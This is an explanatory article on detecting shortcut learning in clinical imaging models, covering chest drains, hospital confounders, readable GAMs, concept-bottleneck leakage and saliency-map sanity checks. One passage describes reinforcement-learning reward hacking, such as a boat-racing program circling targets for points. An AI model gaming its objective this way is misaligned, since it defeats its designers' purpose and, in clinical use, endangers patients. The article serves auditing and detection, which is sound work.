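# Using interpretability to detect when a clinical AI model is gaming its task

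## What it means for a clinical model to game its task

Machine-learning models for medical imaging take in a chest radiograph, a close-up of a mole or an X-ray of a hip, and return a probability that the patient has some condition. Most are deep neural networks. Developers collect thousands of images with known diagnoses and adjust the network's internal weights (about seven million in one common design) until its outputs match the diagnoses, so nobody writes down the rules that produce those outputs. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what in the image, or inside the network, produced a given output. In medicine, people want it largely to catch models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons.

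This can happen with a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. Air gets between the lung and the chest wall, the lung shrinks away, and its edge appears on a radiograph as a thin line with only a dark area beyond it. That edge is the **intended signal**, the evidence the model is supposed to use. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is much easier to see than the line. The drain is a **shortcut**, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the condition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) notes that the literature also uses the terms spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour for much the same thing. A model that scores well in a way its designers did not intend is **gaming the task**, though the phrase does not imply any intention in the model.

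**Confounding** is the most common way for shortcuts to enter medical data. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) defines a confounding variable as one associated with both the explanatory variable and the outcome. Suppose a hospital images its sickest patients with a portable machine at the bedside. Severity then affects both the choice of machine and the chance of pneumonia. Each machine leaves its own traces in the pixels, so those traces predict pneumonia even though they have nothing to do with the lungs. Drains become a shortcut for a different reason. Doctors insert them to treat the disease and they show up in the image, so a model that detects drains is finding patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

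### Why training rewards the drain

Training minimises the model's average error over the whole dataset. The standard error measure for each image is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This measure does not depend on where the evidence came from, so any pixel pattern that predicts the label lowers the error, and a bright tube lowers it sooner than a faint line does.

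Take a constructed set of 1,000 radiographs. Of these, 200 show a pneumothorax, and 160 of the 200 patients already have a drain. Another 40 drains appear among the 800 patients without a pneumothorax (doctors put in drains for other reasons too). Now apply the crudest possible rule, "drain means pneumothorax":

| Group | Patients | The rule's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 160 | pneumothorax | 100% |
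| Pneumothorax, no drain | 40 | healthy | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 40 | pneumothorax | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 760 | healthy | 100% |

The rule gets 920 of 1,000 cases right, so it is 92% accurate, but it misses all 40 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

A model that gives every patient a 20% chance of pneumothorax has an average training error of about 0.50 (in natural logarithms). A model that detects drains, and gives 80% to patients with one and 5% to patients without, has an error of about 0.26. Detecting drains therefore removes roughly half the error without using any information about the lung. A model that reads the lung edge and is right 90% of the time in each of the four groups scores 90% overall, which places it below the drain rule on any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

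**Worst-group accuracy**, the lowest accuracy in any group, distinguishes the drain rule (0%) from the model that reads lungs (90%). *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on hidden patient subgroups in medical imaging, names GroupDRO as the standard way to train for this. GroupDRO minimises error in the worst group instead of the average error. Both the measure and the method require someone to define the groups first, which is a serious limit. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checking performance by recorded attributes misses whatever the clinical record leaves out. An auditor who has no column for "drain present" cannot draw up the table above.

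A closely related problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever brought more of it. Specification gaming is the general name for meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. Reward hacking is the version in which a program collects reward in a way its designers never had in mind. For example, a boat-racing program that earns points for hitting targets may score higher by circling the same few targets than by finishing the race. In both settings, designers chose a measurable stand-in for what they wanted, and optimisation raised that measure without achieving its purpose. But a radiograph classifier takes no actions and cannot tamper with its own score. Its shortcuts were in the data before training began, so someone could in principle look for them there.

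A related fault is training a model on the wrong label. *Burying the Lead*, a 2025 review by Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues of published designs for clinical decision-support tools, gives the example of a tool meant to find patients with high care needs, whose developers trained it on insurance claims for treatment. Claims are a poor measure of need, so a model could predict them from sensible evidence, without using a shortcut, and still fail to find those patients.

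### The cases that made the problem known

Most of the studies below report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the NIH Clinical Center, and kept images from Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images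 alone. The network did better on the combined images than on either hospital's images, as one would expect if a good part of its score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861.

Indiana differs from the other two hospitals in many ways, and with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the 0.815 is an imprecise estimate (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885). A second experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence. They built cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept pneumonia at 5% overall while varying how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When each hospital had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger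 link between hospital and disease raised the network's score on the training hospitals but lowered it in Indiana. Eight years later, using other datasets, Müller and Berens likewise found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strong the confounding was in the training data.

The same paper includes well-known heat maps that highlight a small metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The maps came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital, so they show that the token reveals the hospital but not whether the pneumonia network used it. Covering the token would not have solved much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

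Badgeley and colleagues used matching to test how much a hip fracture model relied on confounders. The model detected fractures in images with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets in which patients with and without fractures had similar values for possible confounders, so the model could no longer use those variables to distinguish them. Matching on age and sex lowered the AUC only to 0.76, while matching on all the recorded patient traits, including body mass index, pain and a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital process variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52 with a confidence interval that included chance, so the model showed no detectable ability to identify fractures in that test set of 411 images.

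Another group's hip-fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same procedure. That dataset had fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier, but a model relying only on shortcuts seems unlikely to have done so well. A fracture model therefore doesn't have to depend on shortcuts as the first one did.

The clearest example involves gentian violet, an ink dermatologists sometimes use to mark a suspicious mole before surgery. Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), photographed the same 130 lesions with and without the ink and ran both sets through a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The share of benign moles the network correctly classified as benign fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, adding 41 false alarms among 107 benign moles. Because the lesions were identical, the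 ink must have caused the difference. Why it had this effect is less certain. The paper only suggests that melanomas in the training images carried markings more often.

The chest drain is also a real case, and its numbers are close to the constructed ones above. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a publicly available network trained on 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed tended to be the ones without drains. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for the presence of a drain and found that 80% of them had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Untreated pneumothoraces can kill and treated ones are usually benign, so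 the overall AUC overstated how well the network performed on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

That gap alone doesn't show how much the network relied on the drain. In the constructed example, a model that detected only drains would have an AUC of about 0.88 overall and just under 0.5 for untreated patients. The real network scored well above that for untreated patients, at 0.77, so it had also learned something about lungs. Some of the gap might also have nothing to do with the drain, if untreated pneumothoraces are generally smaller and harder to see. In the same paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that a hip-fracture network caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, with no shortcut suspected. A gap between subgroups is therefore a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but not proof of one. Imaging the same chest with and without the drain would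 be a more direct test, like photographing a mole with and without ink, but it is not an option.

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, 2021) later tested a commercial chest-radiograph network on subgroups that included patients with and without a chest drain. The network still detected pneumothorax well in all of them, which is also a reason not to generalise too quickly from earlier findings.

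### Encoding and reliance

These studies mix two kinds of finding that should be distinguished. For an image x, h(x) denotes the numbers a network computes internally, and f(x) denotes its final output. The network **encodes** a cue if some classifier can recover the cue from h(x) better than chance. It **relies** on the cue if changing only the cue in the image changes f(x). Winkler's inked moles are evidence of reliance, but the finding that a network can identify the hospital from a radiograph is not.

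Radiographs contain a lot of information that radiologists wouldn't think to look for. Badgeley and colleagues tried to predict 20 variables from hip images, including sex, age, scanner, technician and order priority, and beat chance on every one. Zech and colleagues could tell which department within a single hospital had taken a portable film, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that a Dartmouth team trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans, reaching AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knee X-rays don't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks were presumably picking up cues such as the clinic and the machine, which correlate with who the patients are. Removing some of those cues only led the networks to use others.

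The Dartmouth team also caution that a network that can learn to detect a variable does not necessarily do so when trained for another task. This applies to all such results. A network trained to predict beer drinking shows that the images contain the information, but it does not show whether a fracture network encodes that information or whether the fracture output depends on it.

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) fed chest radiographs to general-purpose and medical image networks, then ran 13 detection methods on the numbers the networks produced internally, looking for traces of sex, age and race. On one large dataset, 6 to 8 of the methods flagged sex, depending on the network, but three of the 13 flag even random data with no signal. Without those three, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 flagged sex and 3 or 4 flagged race. The paper also cites earlier work in which chest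 X-ray models could predict a patient's race. All of this evidence concerns only what models encode. The paper nevertheless misleads readers by treating information about sex or race beyond what the diagnosis explains as the mark of a shortcut. It also says that the scanner perfectly predicted fractures in the hip study, but the images perfectly predicted the scanner.

### What people hope an explanation will do

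*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "Clever Hans" predictor for a model whose seemingly correct results rest on spurious correlations in its training data. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements by his questioners, and that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The paper's example of spurious correlation is a public collection of skin images in which coloured calibration patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. When the researchers pasted such patches into pictures of cancers, their classifier classified significantly more of the cancers as benign.

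In that study, as in Pfungst's, somebody already had an idea of what to test. Interpretability is most needed when nobody does. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a list of groups. Testing at other hospitals helps when the shortcut is local, but doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without chest drains, such a model may miss the condition, and patients may be sent home untreated. An explanation could in theory avoid both problems. If an image showing why the model diagnosed pneumothorax highlights the drain, any radiologist will see what is wrong within seconds. This doesn't require anyone to have thought of drains or labelled them beforehand, and it can reveal the problem before a patient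 is harmed.

The argument is good, and such a tool would fill a real gap. The Mount Sinai researchers' networks were already separating the departments perfectly, but the researchers had to go through images manually to discover that their emergency department used a different make of scanner, whose films were stored with black and white reversed. It is less clear whether the available tools can fill the gap. Heat maps highlighted the ink in Winkler's study, but the researchers had put the ink there themselves and so knew what to look for. Zech and colleagues described the methods of their day, including heat maps, as inexact.

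An audit of a clinical model therefore has to determine whether the model encodes a given cue, whether it relies on that cue, and whether relying on it is wrong.

Older people break their hips more often, so it makes sense for a doctor to take age into account. A model that infers age from the bones and adjusts its score may be doing something equally reasonable, or it may cause trouble, because the doctor will adjust for age again without knowing that the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient data afterwards, as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but no one could have detected it from the image score alone.

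Whether a model is gaming its task depends on what the hospital wants the model for, so no interpretability method can settle the question. A model that identifies pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it is dangerous for deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first, but it might be just what someone needs to find treated cases in an archive.

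## Models whose reasoning can be read directly

Developers can build a model simple enough for people to see what it relies on by reading its calculation. This avoids the need for a separate explanation method, which could be wrong. For patient records, the best-known design of this kind is the **generalised additive model** (GAM), which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves.

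### A sum of curves

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also allows selected pairs of variables:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 if the patient dies, 0 if not), E[y] is its predicted probability, and xⱼ is a single variable such as age. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), a scale on which contributions add up. β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two variables that affect the risk jointly. Logistic regression, which is widely used in medical statistics, is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. The training procedure fits the single curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they improve the fit and keeps the best few.

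A clinician reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reading off the points it adds or subtracts. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive height means more risk than average. In the pneumonia model described below, the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and reaches 0.35 at around 85. If everything else is average, the model gives a 45-year-old a risk of about 8% and an 86-year-old about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the older patient's risk to 30% or more.

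This shows whether the model relies on any given recorded variable. If a variable has a flat curve and belongs to no pair, changing it cannot change the output.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules. One rule it learned was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

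The rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home, even though their lower death rate depended on being admitted.

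The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that problem, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 variables and covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The finished model had 46 curves and 10 pairs of variables. Its asthma graph visibly showed lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers already knew about that pattern, so finding it again is weak evidence that curves expose unknown problems. Better evidence is that the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or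 a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the explanation, though they had not confirmed it.

They propose that an expert either delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the curve averages zero, deleting it doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. The repair is incomplete, but it is quick and visible, and no one could offer a repair like that for the neural network.

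Once the asthma curve is removed, an asthmatic gets the same risk score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. That score is still too low if asthmatics left at home are at much higher risk. Redrawing the curve requires an estimate of that risk, but the records cannot provide one because doctors rarely left these patients untreated. Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical. If someone retrains the model without the asthma variable, the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the dataset, may absorb part of the pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn more generally that adding or removing variables changes the curves of the others.

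They report no test of an edited model. A test on the same records would be misleading because asthmatics in those records died less often, so the repair would look like a mistake. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model good for health insurers and in need of repair only before it guides treatment.

### Concept bottleneck models

A GAM needs meaningful variables, and a single pixel of a radiograph isn't one. A **concept bottleneck model** instead works in two steps. A network, g, turns the image x into a score for each named finding, ĉ = g(x), and a second model, f, predicts the diagnosis from those scores, ŷ = f(ĉ). Developers need training images labelled with both the findings and the diagnosis. A dermatologist could read the scores for a mole, correct one that is wrong, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

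*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, f learns from the true findings. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise λ × (error on the findings) + (error on the diagnosis), where λ sets how much the findings count. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network with no meaningful findings in the middle.

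The weakness of this design is **leakage**, in which the scores carry information beyond the findings they are named after. For example, a pneumothorax model might have a score for "lung edge visible" that is 0.02 for chests with neither an edge nor a drain, and 0.10 for chests with a drain but no edge. A radiologist would read both as "no edge", and the score could be perfectly accurate at a cutoff of 0.5. But the second stage receives the exact numbers, so it can raise the probability of pneumothorax whenever there is a drain. If this signal is spread over a dozen findings, none of the scores has to look odd. Joint training encourages leakage because it reduces error on the diagnosis while barely affecting accuracy on the findings.

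Parisini and colleagues give an example from cancer care. A model recommends treatment from a local biopsy, using named findings such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the named findings covers this, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

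### Measuring leakage

Accuracy won't reveal any of this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage does no direct harm to performance and is therefore hard to detect. Parisini and colleagues measure it by comparing how much each score reveals about the diagnosis with how much the true finding reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

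CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and I(a, b) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. A score of zero means the predicted finding contains no more information about the diagnosis than the true finding. A second measure makes the same comparison for pairs of findings.

Parisini and colleagues also used a simpler check, which an auditor could repeat on any set of images with labelled findings. The check replaces all the predicted findings with the true ones and measures whether the diagnosis gets worse. It shouldn't if the second stage uses only the findings. On synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, two models both scored 100% on the findings and 100% on the task. Given the true findings, one kept its accuracy, while the other scored 67 percentage points lower than a second stage trained on true findings.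 A Drop like this proves leakage, but the researchers stress that a model can pass the check and still leak.

Their leakage score tracked this loss of accuracy well on some synthetic data, with correlations up to 0.84. On the only medical dataset, photographs of skin lesions with 18 labelled features, the correlation was 0.49, the lowest of the eight they report. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure, but they validated it on synthetic data and left real datasets to future work. There is little evidence that anyone can measure leakage reliably in a clinical model.

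The causes of leakage are better understood. Leakage rises when λ is low, when the scores can carry more information than a yes-or-no finding needs, and when the list of findings is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the findings from each dataset and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Concept embedding models can carry the most extra information because they replace each score with a whole vector of numbers. On bird photographs, their accuracy barely changed when developers removed up to 90% of the labelled concepts, so their predictions can't have relied much on those concepts.

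A developer can rule out leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding every score to yes or no, but the model may still game its task if the first stage detects "lung edge visible" from the drain. In the constructed set of 1,000 radiographs, if every pneumothorax has a visible edge, a score that tracks only the drain carries less information about the diagnosis than the true finding does, so its CTL is zero. The model would report a visible edge in treated patients, miss it in all the untreated ones, and pass the leakage test. Its poor accuracy on the finding would show only if someone had labelled the edges independently and checked the patients without drains.

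*Measuring What Matters* (2026) contains a real example of a misleadingly low CTL score. It reports CTL for four designs, each trained once. A plain concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage need not be a fault, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model confined to them will be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models to identify bird species from 22 concepts. The model without leakage reached 48% accuracy. The second model had 500 extra unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts, plus a training penalty for getting the species wrong when given the true concepts, and it reached 73%. It also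 responded well to corrections, and its second stage gave most weight to nearly the same concepts as the first model's did.

This argument about accuracy is convincing, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts leakage as benign only if the extra numbers hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. If a drain predicts the recorded diagnosis better than the named findings do alone, the model must keep the information about the drain to meet this definition. He calls the worry about shortcuts legitimate but doesn't try to answer it, on the grounds that shortcuts affect all deep networks. That is true, but people choose concept bottlenecks in the hope of avoiding such problems.

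### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for directly readable models in 2019. A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a finished model's output, and it may not match what the model did. Rudin argued that nobody should accept that risk in a high-stakes setting when they could use a model that needs no such explanation. The philosopher Alex John London disagreed the same year, arguing that models should be judged by their results, just as doctors prescribe drugs with unknown mechanisms because trials show that they work. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) replies that a model's measured accuracy carries over to new settings less reliably than a drug's effect established in a randomised trial. The pneumonia network that did worse in Indiana is an example.

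The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. For patient records, the evidence from Caruana and colleagues goes against it:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

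The readable model performed essentially as well as the others, though the comparison covers only two datasets and leaves out neural networks. For images, Grote doubts that simple architectures are feasible and prefers designs that combine deep learning with readable parts, such as a mammography network that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Concept bottlenecks are also mixed designs, but they either leak information or lose accuracy whenever the list of findings is incomplete.

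Reviewers can miss problems even in a perfectly readable model if they don't know what to look for. The readmission model in the table has more than 4,000 terms. Rather than try to examine them all, Caruana and colleagues looked at the six terms that added most to risk for each of three patients. The asthma effect was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors know, but they have no reason to question a curve that fits their expectations.

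The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve shows high risk for very slow and very fast hearts and is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. This sounds medically reasonable, but the researchers thought the curve looked odd and found that the dataset had no heart rates in that range, because someone had entered all the normal ones as zero. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, also looks sensible, with low risk at low values, but a zero there usually means that nobody measured it or that the result was assumed normal. The researchers suspect that doctors skip the test for patients who seem healthy. If so, the model's prediction partly reflects the doctor's impression of the patient, just as the pneumothorax network's score probably partly reflected a drain that a doctor had already put in.

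## Attribution maps, from single images to patterns across a dataset

Most medical image models are ordinary deep networks without readable curves or named findings, so an auditor has to use a separate method to explain the model after it is trained. The usual tool is an **attribution map**, or saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Laid over a radiograph, the scores form a heat map.

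### How the main methods work

Suppose a pneumothorax model has only two inputs, each 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it is absent:

logit = −2 + 3 × drain + 1 × lung edge

The logit is the log odds of disease, which converts to a probability through 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A patient with both cues gets a logit of 2, or 88%, and a patient with neither gets −2, or 12%. We can read directly from the weights that the drain counts three times as much as the lung edge. A real network has millions of weights spread over many layers, and attribution methods try to recover a similar measure of how much each part of the image counts.

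The simplest method is the **input gradient**. If S(x) is the model's output for image x, the score for pixel i is

∂S/∂xᵢ

which measures how fast the output changes when that pixel changes very slightly. In the toy model, the gradient of the logit is 3 for the drain and 1 for the lung edge, whoever the patient is. The gradient of the probability is less reliable, because the probability levels off as the model becomes more confident. For a patient with both cues, the gradient for the drain is only 0.31, although removing the drain would lower the probability by 0.61, from 88% to 27%.

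**Integrated gradients** gets round this by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It needs a baseline x̄, an input that stands for "nothing there". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, suggests a black image. The score for pixel i is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program fades the image in from the baseline in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by its total change from the baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) says 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact integral, and calls the choice of baseline an open question. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness. For the toy model's logit and an all-zero baseline, the drain gets 3 and the lung edge gets 1, which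 add up to the rise from −2 to 2. For the probability, the drain gets 57 percentage points and the lung edge gets 19, which add up to the rise from 12% to 88%.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents **SHAP**, a method based on game theory that treats the inputs as players on a team and divides credit for the prediction among them. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. In both of the toy model's possible orders, starting from the same all-zero baseline, adding the drain raises the probability by 61 points and adding the lung edge raises it by 15.

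SHAP gives 61 and 15, while integrated gradients gives 57 and 19, and both pairs add up to 76. Each method is provably the only one with a certain set of desirable properties, but the two sets differ. When a model's output is more than a simple sum, there is no single correct answer for how much the drain contributed.

An image has thousands of pixels, too many to try every order. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose approximation, Kernel SHAP, assumes the inputs are independent. This assumption suits an audit of shortcuts poorly, since shortcuts exist because two things in the data tend to occur together.

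**Grad-CAM** computes its scores from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer has hundreds of channels, one per learned pattern, and each channel holds a value for every cell of a coarse grid over the image, often 7 by 7. To weight each channel, the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's values and averages it over the grid. It then sums the weighted channels, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the result as a coarse map of the regions that matter for the prediction. Class activation mapping, an older version, takes the weights directly from the network's final layer.

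### A sound-looking map for a missed patient

The toy model's scores, measured from the all-zero baseline, look like this for four kinds of patient:

| Drain | Lung edge | Drain's score | Lung edge's score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | visible | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| present | not visible | 3 | 0 | 73% |
| absent | visible | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| absent | not visible | 0 | 0 | 12% |

The third row shows the untreated patient. The model gives a 27% probability of pneumothorax and misses the disease, but the map highlights only the lung edge, as a radiologist would want. An auditor who started with the model's mistakes would see the right anatomy highlighted and might conclude that this pneumothorax was too faint to detect.

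The map correctly shows that a drain adds nothing to the score, because there is no drain. But the probability is low because the model needs a drain to reach a high one, and a map measured from zero cannot show the effect of something missing. The drain's influence appears only in patients who have one, and the model classifies most of those patients correctly.

A different baseline would expose the problem. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that SHAP divides up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. In the constructed set of 1,000 radiographs, a fifth of the patients have a drain and, if every pneumothorax shows a lung edge, a fifth have a lung edge. Compared with the average prediction for this set, the untreated patient's lung edge scores +0.8 and the missing drain scores −0.6, so the auditor can see that the absence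 of a drain counted against the diagnosis. The toy model has a named input for the drain, but in a radiograph a missing drain has no pixels of its own, and any negative score would be scattered over the places where drains usually lie.

Common ways of drawing heat maps make this worse. Grad-CAM discards negative totals. Many programs also rescale each map to a maximum of 1, so the brightest spot is equally bright for a patient at 27% and one at 88%.

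### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

A more basic fault of some methods is that their maps have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that several kinds of map look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that outlines objects without using a trained model, and proposed two tests.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the new map with the original. A network with random weights can't diagnose anything, so if the map hardly changes, it did not reflect what the network had learned. The other test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network memorises over 95% of them but does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those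 of the network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how the images relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even as random numbers replaced more and more of the weights. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by the Grad-CAM map.

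In an integrated gradients map of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map, and the rank correlation between the two maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map retains some of the image's structure. Heat maps often show only the size of a score and not its sign, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for one from a network trained on real labels.

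Researchers now routinely use these tests to evaluate new methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated them and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them for networks that locate objects. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) used a small network and synthetic images, and every method it compared passed, so the test could not help in choosing between them.

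*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal when the weights changed, and concludes from this that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That doesn't follow, because passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Integrated gradients would pass on the toy model, because changing the weights 3 and 1 changes the scores, but the untreated patient's map would be just as misleading as before.

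### Why the location is not enough

Even a faithful map only scores locations in an image. The inner end of a chest drain lies between the lung and the chest wall, often close to the lung edge. On a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers about 2% of the image, so a single bright cell can contain both the drain and the lung edge. A radiologist who expects the model to use the lung edge will probably assume the model used it.

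Some shortcuts, such as the traces a scanner leaves on a film, are spread across the whole image. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most individual regions of a radiograph were enough to identify the hospital. A heat map centred on the lungs would be expected from a model that detects disease there, but a model that relies on the scanner's grain in that area could produce the same map.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent shortcuts by training the classifier's activation maps as well as its diagnoses. The study used a public collection of 21,165 chest films, each with a mask outlining the lungs. A second network learns to distinguish real lung masks from the classifier's activation maps, while the classifier learns to produce maps that the second network mistakes for real masks and still get the diagnosis right.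 The paper reports more lung-focused maps and more robust predictions. It also measures how much of the map falls outside the mask, which it calls framing sensitivity.

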